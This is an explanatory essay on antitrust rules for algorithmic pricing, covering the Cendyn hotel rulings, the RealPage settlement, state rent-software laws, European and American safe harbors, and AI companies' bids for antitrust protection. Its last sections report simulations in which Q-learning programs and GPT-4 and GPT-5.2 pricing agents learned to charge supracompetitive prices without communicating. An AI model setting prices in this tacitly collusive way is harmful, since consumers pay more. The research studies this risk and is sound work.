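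The *Twombly* standard reduces false positives and running costs, but it also ends some good cases before anyone looks at the evidence. This is a particular problem for people who suspect price-fixing through pricing software, since the evidence they need may be in the vendor's code.

Plaintiffs can still rely on circumstantial evidence. They have to describe parallel conduct, such as competitors raising prices together, and also what courts call plus factors, which make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. The Third Circuit lists a motive to conspire, conduct that would hurt the firm if the market were competitive, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. In a market with few sellers, the first two may prove little. The gas station owners have a motive to keep prices high and don't undercut each other, but they haven't agreed to anything.

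### The same software in two casino cities

Federal appeals courts have applied these rules to the same vendor, Cendyn, and reached opposite results. Cendyn sells software that recommends room rates to hotels. Guests at casino hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued, claiming that the hotels had used the software to overcharge them.

In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas guests' case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in April 2026. The guests had originally alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a shared partner (the hub). Such a conspiracy is illegal per se only if the competitors have also agreed with each other, an agreement courts call the rim of the wheel.

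According to Arnold & Porter, the guests had dropped that theory by the time of the appeal. They argued instead that the hotels' separate license agreements with Cendyn, taken together, restrained trade. The court saw those licenses as ordinary sales contracts that left every hotel free to set its own prices.

The Atlantic City guests kept the hub-and-spoke theory. A trial judge dismissed their case too, but the Third Circuit revived it on July 29, 2026. Arnold & Porter describes this as the first time a federal appeals court let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss.

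One important difference between the Las Vegas and Atlantic City cases was the alleged data sharing. The Las Vegas guests had not alleged that the software used one hotel's confidential information to set another's prices, and the Ninth Circuit indicated that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared such information among its customers. The Atlantic City guests alleged that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its current room rates and occupancy, that the software combined these figures to recommend rates, and that every hotel knew the others were taking part.

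The other difference was how closely the hotels followed the software's recommendations. The Ninth Circuit noted that the Las Vegas guests had not alleged that hotels were required to accept the recommendations. The Atlantic City hotels could also choose their own rates, but guests there alleged that the hotels accepted the software's rates 90 percent of the time. They also alleged that staff needed special permission to override a rate, that staff were supposed to do so only in "extreme circumstances", and that Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it overrode rates.

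The defendants argued that there was no agreement because they could override the software's recommendations. The Third Circuit replied that competitors fix a price when they agree on it, even if they do not always charge it. It accepted that hotels that routinely departed from the recommendations might have a good defense.

The guests supported their theory with market data. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy fell 8 percent while their room revenue rose about 22 percent. In 2022 they rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25 percent more. The court found this suspicious because a casino hotel with empty rooms has a strong reason to cut its rates. Its guests also gamble, and casinos produced more than half of the industry's revenue in Atlantic City.

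The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion, but the hotels may have been charging too little before. Or the software may have maximized room revenue and ignored gambling, in which case each hotel would have raised its rates regardless of what the others did. The figures also didn't fit the Hard Rock, which opened in 2018. Its prices had no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose.

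The court did not have to choose between these explanations, because at this stage it had to accept the guests' factual allegations as true. It made no finding about how the software works, and it refused to make the guests explain the algorithm before they had access to it. So the two rulings don't show that Cendyn's software is lawful in Nevada and unlawful in New Jersey. The Las Vegas guests may have left out something true, the Atlantic City guests may have alleged something false, or hotels in the two cities may have used the software differently.

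The two rulings risk different mistakes. If the software did pool confidential data in Las Vegas, *Gibson* is a false negative that discovery might have prevented. If it did not do so in Atlantic City, the hotels will pay for years of litigation over acceptable conduct, or settle to avoid it. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the defendants, warned the court about the second risk and asked whether gas stations would break the law by using the same spreadsheet formulas. The court answered that those stations would use their spreadsheets separately, whereas Cendyn allegedly combined the hotels' confidential data and coordinated prices for most of the market.

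That answer gives vendors a fairly clear way to reduce their risk, which is to keep each customer's confidential data separate. According to Morrison Foerster, Glad similarly advised companies to know what data go into a pricing tool and whether it pools competitors' information. He also noted that the Atlantic City decision came at an early stage of a civil case and would not be enough for a criminal conviction.

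### What RealPage agreed to

The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage addresses the concern about data with specific rules. RealPage may train its software on competing landlords' nonpublic data only if the data is at least 12 months old and excludes active leases. The software may not use any of that nonpublic data when it recommends a rent.

The age limit makes sense because a lease signed last week shows what a competitor is charging now, while one from two years ago mostly shows how much extra renters pay for a balcony or a June move-in. The antitrust agencies applied a similar idea in their safe harbors for exchanging information, which they have since withdrawn.

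Old records could still show how landlords in one neighborhood tend to behave, so the settlement also bars RealPage from using models that estimate geographic effects for areas smaller than a state. RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned the prices of competing landlords. It must also stop surveying landlords for competitively sensitive information, and its staff may not discuss trends based on nonpublic data at meetings about the software. RealPage agreed to accept a court-appointed monitor and to help the department in its case against the landlords.

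The main risk is a false negative, because RealPage can still use advertised rents, which could keep rents high without anyone sharing confidential data. A smaller risk is a false positive, because the limit on local models may stop RealPage from using other owners' old leases to learn that demand near a university peaks in August, even if this would only help a landlord fill empty apartments.

These rules bind RealPage but not its competitors, and other plaintiffs can still ask a court to decide whether RealPage's software broke the law. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states opposed RealPage's attempt to use the federal settlement to end their case. Morrison Foerster reports that a court has allowed a coalition of state attorneys general to continue suing RealPage and three landlords.

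### Laws written for pricing software

Some legislatures have written prohibitions that apply directly to pricing software instead of waiting for the courts. Some of these prohibitions don't require proof of an agreement.

In 2024, San Francisco became the first city to forbid selling or using software that analyzes competitors' nonpublic data to advise landlords on rents or on whether to leave apartments vacant. The ordinance is narrower than the ban on all algorithmic rent-setting that Hartline and colleagues criticized. Philadelphia and Minneapolis have since passed their own bans.

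The San Francisco ordinance makes enforcement easier, because the city can prove its case from the software's data and function without finding out what the landlords said to each other. It risks false positives where pooling data does no harm, as when two small landlords with 1 percent of the market combine their records to learn how long apartments stay empty. It also risks a false negative, because it doesn't ban software that relies on advertised rents.

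California took a different approach with AB 325, which came into force in January 2026 and covers prices for all kinds of goods and services. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. It forbids people to use or distribute one only if they do so as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else to adopt the recommended price.

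The first prohibition adds little, since such agreements were already illegal. The second could apply to a vendor that punishes customers for ignoring its recommendations, even if those customers had no agreement with each other. Tacit collusion without coercion remains lawful, so the main risk in these prohibitions is still a false negative.

AB 325 also changes what a plaintiff must write in a complaint under California's antitrust law. The complaint has to make an agreement plausible, but it doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. That should help plaintiffs who can describe suspicious prices but can't yet see the software, so fewer illegal agreements should go unchallenged. The change will probably also put more harmless firms through discovery, which *Twombly* was meant to prevent.

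New York's law, which took effect on December 15, 2025, is the broadest of these. It bans landlords from using software that performs a "coordinating function", and it also bars anyone from licensing such software in a way that facilitates an agreement among landlords not to compete (HSF Kramer, *New York's prohibition on algorithmic rental pricing programs goes into effect*, 2025).

Paul Weiss' *New York restricts use of algorithms in setting residential rents*, another law firm's analysis, explains that software performs this function if it collects information from several landlords, analyzes it, and recommends rents or other lease terms. The information can be about past or current rents, and can be public or private. A landlord can break the law by using the software while knowing that it works this way, or while aware of a substantial risk that it does. The firm concludes that the law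 appears to set a per se standard, since it doesn't require proof that anyone harmed competition.

The table compares how each set of rules treats rent software, depending on the data the software uses. The New York column shows the law as written, before a court blocked part of it.

| Data used | Sherman Act | RealPage settlement | San Francisco | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
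| Landlord's own records | Lawful without an agreement | Allowed | Lawful | Lawful without an agreement or coercion | Lawful |
| Competitors' advertised rents | Lawful without an agreement | Allowed | Lawful | Lawful without an agreement or coercion | Unlawful |
| Competitors' confidential records over a year old, for training only | Lawful without an agreement | Allowed if the leases are inactive | Unclear | Lawful without an agreement or coercion | Unlawful |
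| Competitors' current confidential records | Possible evidence of an agreement | Forbidden | Unlawful | Lawful without an agreement or coercion | Unlawful |

Of these rules, only New York's ban would stop software from coordinating rents through public advertisements even if no one proves an agreement or coercion. To reduce the risk of false negatives, the legislature accepted many more false positives. For example, the ban would also stop a landlord from using a program that reads the same advertisements and recommends a lower rent for an apartment that has been empty for months.

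### Why a court blocked part of New York's law

RealPage challenged the law in federal court before it took effect. According to Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, the company asked for a preliminary injunction in November 2025, and Attorney General Letitia James asked the court in January to dismiss the case. James argued that the software can let landlords charge much higher rents than they could in a competitive market.

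RealPage claimed that the law restricts speech, because a recommended rent is a form of expression. According to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026), the state answered that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct, not protected speech. James compared landlords who use the recommendations to the spokes in a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni blocked the provision on landlords' use of the recommendations. As Devlin explains, she held that the recommendations are commercial speech even though software produces them. A restriction on commercial speech must pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to directly advance a substantial government interest and reasonably fit that goal. Caproni found that RealPage would probably succeed in showing that the provision fails this test, though Law360's *RealPage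 Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she considered the company only "marginally" likely to win.

The test gives legislatures a legal reason to care about false positives, because each harmless recommendation a law forbids makes it harder for the state to show that the law reasonably fits the goal of preventing collusion. San Francisco's ordinance might be easier to defend because it covers only nonpublic data, although it also restricts recommendations. Devlin expects the ruling to matter beyond housing, since many businesses use software that recommends prices.

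Legislatures may face less legal risk if they require disclosure instead of banning a practice. New York also requires merchants to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set an individual price (Foley & Lardner, *How companies can roll with NY's new algorithmic pricing rules*, 2025). A different federal judge upheld that law in 2025, noting that courts treat compelled disclosures differently from restrictions on speech (excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). But a disclosure requirement doesn't stop the pricing practice, so it leaves a larger risk of false negatives than a ban.

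The New York injunction is temporary and covers only part of the rent law. The attorney general has asked the court to reconsider and lift it, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*. Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage has urged the court to keep it in place. The latest reports do not mention a ruling on the state's request.

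## How antitrust safe harbors worked and why some were withdrawn

Under a prohibition, a business often has to guess how a court will judge a new practice. Competition authorities have tried to reduce this uncertainty by describing conduct they accept or by approving it in advance. Europe did this on the largest scale. For four decades, firms there asked officials in Brussels to approve their agreements one at a time.

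### Europe's permission system

Like section 1 of the Sherman Act, Article 85 of the 1957 Treaty of Rome, now Article 101 of its successor, prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It also makes them void, so no court will enforce them. Its third paragraph allows an exemption for an agreement that improves production, distribution or technology and gives customers a fair share of the benefit. The agreement must also not restrict competition more than necessary or eliminate it from a large part of the market.

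The treaty's negotiators couldn't settle who should decide whether an agreement qualified for an exemption, according to the European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999). They left the question to the member governments, which chose prior approval in 1962. Under their Regulation 17, only the Commission, the executive body of what is now the European Union, could grant an exemption, and a firm that wanted one had to notify the Commission of its agreement.

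Suppose a French tractor maker gave one Belgian dealer the exclusive right to sell its tractors in Belgium. If the agreement restricted competition, it was void until the Commission exempted it, even if it gave farmers better service. The firms didn't have to notify the Commission of the agreement, but notifying protected them from fines, and without it the dealer might be unable to enforce the contract. This need for approval made the system closer to a license than to a safe harbor.

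Prior approval made some sense in 1962. The Commission knew little about the markets it was supposed to supervise, and it could learn about them from notifications. Victims rarely thought of complaining to it. Italy and Luxembourg had no competition law, so their courts and lawyers had no experience with it.

But firms notified far more agreements than the Commission could examine, and by 1967 it had accumulated 37,450 cases. To grant a formal exemption, it had to investigate, publish a notice inviting comments, consult a committee of national officials, and adopt and publish a decision. By the 1990s it had to publish the notice and the decision in 11 languages.

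The Commission therefore began sending "comfort letters" in the early 1970s, in which a senior official told the firm that its agreement seemed to fall outside the prohibition or to qualify for exemption. By the late 1990s the Commission was sending 150 to 200 a year, and it closed more than 90 percent of notifications informally, with a letter or by filing the case away. Formal decisions accounted for only 6 percent of the cases it closed between 1988 and 1998.

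Comfort letters were quick but protected firms less than an exemption did. The European Court of Justice held in 1980 that they didn't bind national courts, which could treat a letter as one fact among others. So the tractor dealer could wait months for a letter and still lose in a Belgian court. Other firms learned little from the letters because the Commission rarely published anything about the agreements it had cleared.

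### Why Europe stopped approving agreements

The system also found very little harmful conduct. In more than 35 years, the Commission made only nine decisions prohibiting a notified agreement that nobody had complained about. Members of a price-fixing cartel had no reason to notify the Commission of their agreement, so its officials spent much of their time reading contracts from firms that expected approval. Between 1988 and 1998, only 13 percent of the Commission's new cases were investigations it started on its own initiative.

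The system probably achieved more than the nine prohibitions. Some firms must have removed harmful clauses before notifying, and the Commission could ask for changes without prohibiting anything. But hurried officials may also have approved agreements they should have stopped. Whatever the system achieved, it left officials little time for the agreements that nobody had notified.

Some companies used notification to obstruct enforcement. National authorities and courts couldn't grant exemptions, and the authorities lost their power over a case once the Commission opened proceedings. A firm under investigation by a national authority could therefore slow the investigation down by notifying its agreement to the Commission. The law firm WilmerHale (2002) described the same tactic in a bulletin on the reform. The tactic worked because applying gave firms some protection before anyone had checked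 whether they deserved it.

The Commission considered keeping the system and making it faster. One option was to treat an agreement as exempt if officials raised no objection within six months. The Commission rejected this because it would have encouraged even more firms to notify, and it didn't have the staff to review so many agreements before the deadline. Agreements that nobody had read would then have become lawful automatically, including harmful ones.

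Regulation 1/2003, which took effect in May 2004, abolished notification. An agreement that meets the conditions for exemption is now valid from the day the parties sign it, without a prior decision. Firms assess their own agreements, usually with the help of lawyers. In a dispute, the authority or plaintiff must prove that the agreement restricts competition, and the firm must then prove that the agreement meets the conditions for exemption.

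This was possible partly because four decades of decisions and court rulings under the old system had made it fairly easy for lawyers to predict which agreements would qualify, so officials no longer had to tell each firm separately. Self-assessment would have been much riskier in 1962, before those decisions and rulings existed.

Prior approval is more useful when a mistake is hard to reverse. In its white paper, the Commission proposed keeping it for large joint ventures in which firms combine part of their production, because an authority can't easily separate two firms' factories afterward.

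### Block exemptions

Block exemptions survived from the old system in a better form. The Commission began exempting whole categories of agreement in the 1960s to reduce the number of notifications. A firm whose agreement met the conditions of a block exemption was protected without notifying anyone.

The early block exemptions listed the clauses that an agreement could contain. Firms wrote their contracts to match the list, even when a different clause would have suited them better and harmed nobody. In 1999 the European Commission admitted that its regulations had become a straitjacket. The newer regulations list the seriously harmful clauses instead, called hardcore restrictions. They protect every agreement in a category unless it contains one of these restrictions or the firms' market shares are too high.

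The current regulation on supply and distribution agreements, adopted in 2022, protects them if neither the supplier nor the buyer has more than 30 percent of its market. For example, it protects an agreement in which a shoe manufacturer with a 12 percent market share gives a small chain of shops the exclusive right to sell its running shoes in Portugal. If the manufacturer also dictates the shops' prices for the shoes, the whole agreement loses its protection, because resale price-fixing is a hardcore restriction. If the manufacturer's share instead grows to 40 percent, the agreement will eventually fall outside the block exemption. It may still be lawful, but the firms then have to assess it individually.

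The market-share ceiling limits the damage when the safe harbor protects a harmful agreement. A manufacturer with 12 percent of the market usually can't do much harm, because shops and customers can turn to other brands. The Commission can therefore protect that manufacturer's agreements without examining them, and accept that a few will be harmful.

A market-share ceiling can be hard to apply because economists can argue at length about how to define the market. The manufacturer may have 12 percent of the market for all sports shoes but 40 percent for running shoes. A fixed ceiling also gives firms a reason to stay just below it, as some do with merger-reporting thresholds.

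The Commission can correct a block exemption that turns out to be too generous. If many small manufacturers each sign exclusive agreements with shops, the agreements together may leave a newcomer with nowhere to sell, even though no single one would. The Commission can then withdraw protection from particular agreements, and a national authority can do the same for its own territory. The regulations also expire, and the 2022 regulation runs until 2034. When its predecessor expired, the Commission reconsidered the rules for online platforms and removed protection from clauses that forbid sellers from offering customers better terms on a competing platform.

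### Safety zones for exchanging information

US antitrust agencies published safe harbors, which they called safety zones, though the country never had a notification system like Europe's. The best known one covered surveys of prices and wages in health care. A hospital that wants to hire nurses needs to know roughly what other hospitals pay. But if hospitals tell each other exactly what they pay, they may find it easier to keep wages down.

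In policy statements issued in the 1990s, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission promised not to challenge a written survey of this kind, "absent extraordinary circumstances", if it met these conditions:

- A third party, such as a consultant or trade association, managed the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published statistic, and none accounted for more than 25 percent of it by weight.
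- The results were combined so that nobody could identify what a particular provider charged or paid.

Each condition makes coordination harder. Hospitals, like the gas station owners, have less reason to compete if their rivals will find out and match them at once. When the data is at least three months old, a hospital that offers nurses a raise has time to recruit before the raise shows up in the survey. The five-contributor minimum and the 25 percent limit make it harder to work out which hospital offered the raise.

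If a survey failed a condition, the agencies would ask whether its harm to competition outweighed its benefits, rather than treat it as automatically illegal. They warned, however, that exchanges of future prices were very likely to be anticompetitive. If a survey led hospitals to agree on wages or prices, the agreement was illegal per se.

An organizer could check most of the safety zone's conditions in an afternoon without asking anyone for permission. Schaeffer and Di Vincenzo, lawyers at Milbank, write that companies in many other industries also designed their surveys to meet the conditions, and that the agencies tacitly accepted this. A rule for hospitals therefore became an informal rule for much of the economy, including markets the agencies had not considered when they chose the numbers.

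### Why the Justice Department withdrew them

The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023. It explained in *Justice Department Withdraws Outdated Enforcement Policy Statements* that health care had changed and that the statements had become "overly permissive on certain subjects, such as information sharing". It would judge conduct case by case instead. The announcement did not mention algorithms.

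Doha Mekki, a senior official in the department's Antitrust Division, had discussed them in a speech at about the same time. According to Schaeffer and Di Vincenzo, Mekki argued that technology had undermined three of the conditions.

The first was the age of the data. Mekki warned that machine learning and pricing algorithms can make historical data more valuable to competitors. A three-month-old survey doesn't show a manager what a rival charges today, but a program trained on several years of such data may learn how the rival usually reacts to a price cut, which can stay useful long afterward. RealPage's later settlement sets the minimum age at 12 months.

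The second was the pooling of data, because modern software can separate combined figures. Suppose five hospitals of equal size report an average nurse's wage of $40 an hour. A sixth hospital of the same size joins, and the next survey reports an average of $41. If the first five haven't changed their wages, the sixth must be paying $46. Both surveys have enough contributors, and no hospital accounts for more than 25 percent of the data. The second survey arguably breaks the rule against identifying a provider, but an organizer who looked at it alone wouldn't notice. This calculation can be done by hand, but software can repeat it for hundreds of surveys and job titles.

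The third condition was the use of a third party. The agencies had imagined someone who collects the figures, publishes an average and keeps the rest secret. A software vendor is also a third party, but it may use the figures to recommend a price to every contributor. Mekki noted that such a third party can worsen the effect on competition.

Mekki also cited the department's cases in the poultry, local advertising and telecommunications industries, where, in Mekki's account, firms had met the conditions of the safety zone and still distorted competition, even in markets with many sellers. In the poultry case, the department alleged that at least 15 companies had exchanged information about wages and benefits for decades. This is evidence that the harbor produced false negatives, but it comes from the department's own allegations and doesn't show how often the harbor protected harmless surveys.

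The department could have repaired the safety zone by requiring older data or excluding surveys that feed pricing software. Instead it withdrew the protection from everyone, including a group of rural clinics that publishes an average wage once a year. The law did not change, so the clinics' survey is probably still lawful, but they may now have to pay a lawyer to confirm it. Schaeffer and Di Vincenzo still recommend the old precautions but warn that these precautions may no longer be enough.

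The safety zone and the European block exemptions both used simple numbers as proxies for something harder to measure. Market share is still a reasonable, though imperfect, sign of whether a firm can harm customers, but the age of data became a much worse sign of whether the data can help firms coordinate. The American statements also had no expiry date that would have forced the agencies to review them.

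### No replacement yet

The FTC withdrew its support for the health care statements later in 2023, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists both agencies as having withdrawn them. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They said the guidelines no longer provided reliable guidance for modern markets, according to the law firm Wiley in *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*.

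According to Williams Mullen's *New Antitrust Collaboration Guidelines Comment Deadline Approaches*, many health care companies rely heavily on joint research and development, and those guidelines contained a safety zone for it. The zone generally protected a project if at least three other independent groups had the means and incentive to do similar research.

In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain. The FTC suggested possible subjects, including algorithmic pricing and data sharing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbors for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. Comments closed in May. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still revising the guidelines, and the latest reports do not mention a finished version.

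### A harbor for low prices

The American safe harbor for predatory pricing has lasted since 1993, although it clearly misses some harm. A firm engages in predatory pricing when it cuts its prices to drive out a competitor and then raises them once the competitor has gone.

The Supreme Court set out the test in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco*. Liggett, a small cigarette maker owned by Brooke Group, had begun selling cheap generic cigarettes in 1980. Brown & Williamson, a larger company with about 12 percent of the market, introduced its own generics and started a price war. Liggett claimed that Brown & Williamson was selling at a loss to force Liggett to raise the price of generics, so that fewer smokers would give up expensive brands.

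The Court required a plaintiff to prove that the defendant had priced below an appropriate measure of its costs and had a realistic prospect of recovering its losses later through higher prices. Liggett lost on the second point, even though the Court accepted that a jury could have found that prices were below cost for 18 months.

A firm that keeps its prices above cost is therefore generally safe from a predatory pricing claim. A firm that prices below cost loses that protection but hasn't necessarily broken the law, because the plaintiff still has to show that the firm could recover its losses. The Court did not decide which measure of cost to use, because the parties had agreed on average variable cost. For cigarettes, this includes tobacco and packaging but excludes expenses that don't depend on output, such as rent.

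Suppose an established bakery spends $2 on each loaf and sells it for $3.50. A new bakery opens nearby and spends $2.60 on a loaf because it is still small. The established bakery cuts its price to $2.40 until the new one closes, then goes back to $3.50. Customers get cheaper bread for a few months and then pay the old price for years, when they might have had two competing bakeries. Under the test, this is lawful because the established bakery never sold below its own cost.

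The Court accepted false negatives like this one because it saw no practical way to stop them without discouraging ordinary price cuts. A judge who ruled against the bakery would have to say how far it was allowed to lower its price when a competitor arrived. Other established firms would then hesitate to cut their prices, and their customers would pay more. Customers also benefit from every price cut, even a predatory one, at least until the price goes up again.

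The test is also easy to follow, since a bakery can use its own accounts to compare its price with its costs. A fair price or the owner's motives would be much harder to establish. Unlike the age of survey data, the relation between price and cost is closely related to the question that matters, because a firm that makes money on each sale has an ordinary business reason to sell.

The test works less well for software. If serving one more customer costs a company almost nothing, nearly any price is above its variable cost, and the harbor protects very aggressive pricing. Courts have also kept the test partly because they believed that predatory pricing is rare. Plaintiffs seldom win under such a strict rule, so the lack of successful cases can't show whether that belief is correct.

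### AI companies ask for protection

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI developers to cooperate in slowing AI progress and improving safety. In the essay, he suggested that the US government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. Within days, OpenAI said it was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal, 2026).

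Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18. They claim that the public statements were part of an illegal agreement to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

The legal risk depends on what the companies want to do together. If they tell each other about a new way to trick their models into giving dangerous advice, each can fix its own product, and customers benefit. If they agree to delay their next models by six months, customers get less than competition would have given them. The companies would argue that the delay makes everyone safer, but antitrust courts may refuse to consider that argument.

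In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so a court could not accept the argument that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would face a similar difficulty if they argued that competition makes them careless.

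Officials have been skeptical of an exemption. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, because the companies could use it to collude. AI companies have since approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration has called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

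Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US enforcer said the authorities need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already gives AI companies more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

The suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement among the leading companies to slow down could protect them from competition with each other and, if it also bound newcomers, from new competitors. But if competition is pushing companies to release dangerous systems, and fear of lawsuits prevents them from agreeing on precautions, refusing antitrust protection could contribute to harm that no later court judgment can undo.

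### Letters instead of an exemption

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of a panel of antitrust experts on the request. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, but many favored guidance from the agencies. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because an agency can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. This flexibility matters because nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do in two years.

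Several panelists recommended business review letters. A company or group describes a plan to the Justice Department before carrying it out, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to share information about cybersecurity threats. AI companies could ask for a similar letter about sharing test results, and promise not to discuss prices or release dates.

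These letters resemble Europe's comfort letters, but a few AI companies would not send the department 37,450 requests. Replies could still be too slow. In the 1990s the agencies promised to answer requests about health care surveys within 90 days of receiving all the information they needed, and an AI company may release a new model sooner than that. One panelist asked for "prompt (!)" replies, and another doubted that today's agencies would perform well.

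A business review letter also has the comfort letter's main weakness, which is that it doesn't bind the courts. The department can change its position, and subscribers can sue even if it doesn't. A letter would therefore help with cooperation that is probably lawful anyway, such as sharing test results, but would give little protection to an agreement to delay new models.

Only Congress could remove the risk of private lawsuits, though it could also reduce that risk without granting an exemption. Under a 1984 law, since extended, competitors that report a joint research venture to the government pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust case, instead of the usual triple damages. Courts must also judge the venture under the rule of reason. The law could cover a shared laboratory for testing AI models, but it generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict the members' other research,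 so it would do little to protect an agreement to slow AI development.

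## Forbidding pricing algorithms that sustain collusion

The antitrust rules described so far mostly depend on an agreement between firms, but software may be able to keep prices high without one. Suppose two online booksellers separately buy programs that learn to set prices by trial and error. Neither manager knows what the other has bought, or understands how either program works. After some months both programs charge more than the managers used to, and both firms earn more. Harrington (2019) gives this example in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* and concludes that the firms have probably not broken US law, because nobody agreed to anything. To prevent such pricing, a lawmaker would have to forbid the programs themselves.

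### How simulated sellers learned to charge more

The best-known evidence that this could happen comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Its simulated sellers used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each seller's program keeps a table that scores every price it could charge, with separate scores for each pair of prices the two sellers might have charged last time. The program usually picks the price with the highest score, occasionally tries another, and adjusts that price's score according to the profit that follows.

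Two sellers chose among 15 prices. Each unit cost 1 to supply, the competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.93. Without communicating, the sellers captured about 85 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would have earned. Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to cut its price for one period. The rival cut its price too, and both prices gradually rose again. They interpreted the rival's cut as punishment, which would make undercutting as pointless as it was for the gas station owners. They found much the same when they varied costs, demand and the number of sellers.

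Harrington reports that in an earlier version with only two possible prices, the programs needed an average of 165,000 periods to learn to collude, or about 115 days if they changed prices every minute. They ended up competing about 18 percent of the time and using some form of collusive strategy more than half the time.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how Q-learning works and saw no immediate reason to think it would easily lead to collusion. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, cite them among critics who see practical obstacles, because a firm would have to pay for a long training period and competitors could then easily exploit the program. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), there is also no evidence that firms commonly set prices with Q-learning.

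Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied real prices at German gas stations. According to Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, pricing software there raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because software that only forecast demand better should also have helped a station whose rival set prices by hand. But it isn't clear from margins alone whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or only reacted to them faster. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, found no documented case of self-learning programs colluding by themselves, and no European authority had penalized a firm for it.

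### High prices without a working punishment

Later experiments confirm the high prices but cast doubt on the explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the same kind of market, then switched off learning and examined the finished programs. Prices had settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. After one seller was forced to cut its price, its rival also cut its price in 1,013 pairs, as rivals had in the original experiment.

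But when the researchers forced a seller to raise its price, the rival also cut its own price in 960 pairs. A cartel member would have no obvious reason to punish a price increase. In about nine pairs out of ten, prices returned to their usual pattern from any starting point, so their return after a price cut is weak evidence of punishment.

The supposed punishment was also too weak. A one-period price cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs, but the best plan for deviating would have earned a seller 17.5 percent more on average. Prices stayed high because the programs had never learned that better strategy.

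Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, is less skeptical. Frick's algorithms could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, and in 36 percent of simulations they had learned punishments that made one-period price cuts unprofitable. However, the Q-learning sellers also mostly passed that test, and a better-planned price cut would still have been profitable.

A ban on pricing programs that punish price cuts may miss programs that keep prices high in some other way, even though buyers pay the same high price in both cases.

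### Sellers run by language models

Language models avoid the long training period because developers have already trained them on huge amounts of text. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 compete for 300 periods, telling each to maximize long-run profit. The models could see past prices but couldn't send each other messages, and nothing in their instructions suggested colluding. Across 42 runs, the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. A 2026 revision of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

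Small changes in wording affected the models' prices. One set of instructions, which warned against undermining profitability, brought profits close to monopoly levels. The other, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, led to lower prices that were still above the competitive level. When the researchers inserted sentences about avoiding a price war into the models' notes, the models charged more. A regulator would have trouble writing a list of forbidden phrases because even a sentence about protecting profits can have this effect.

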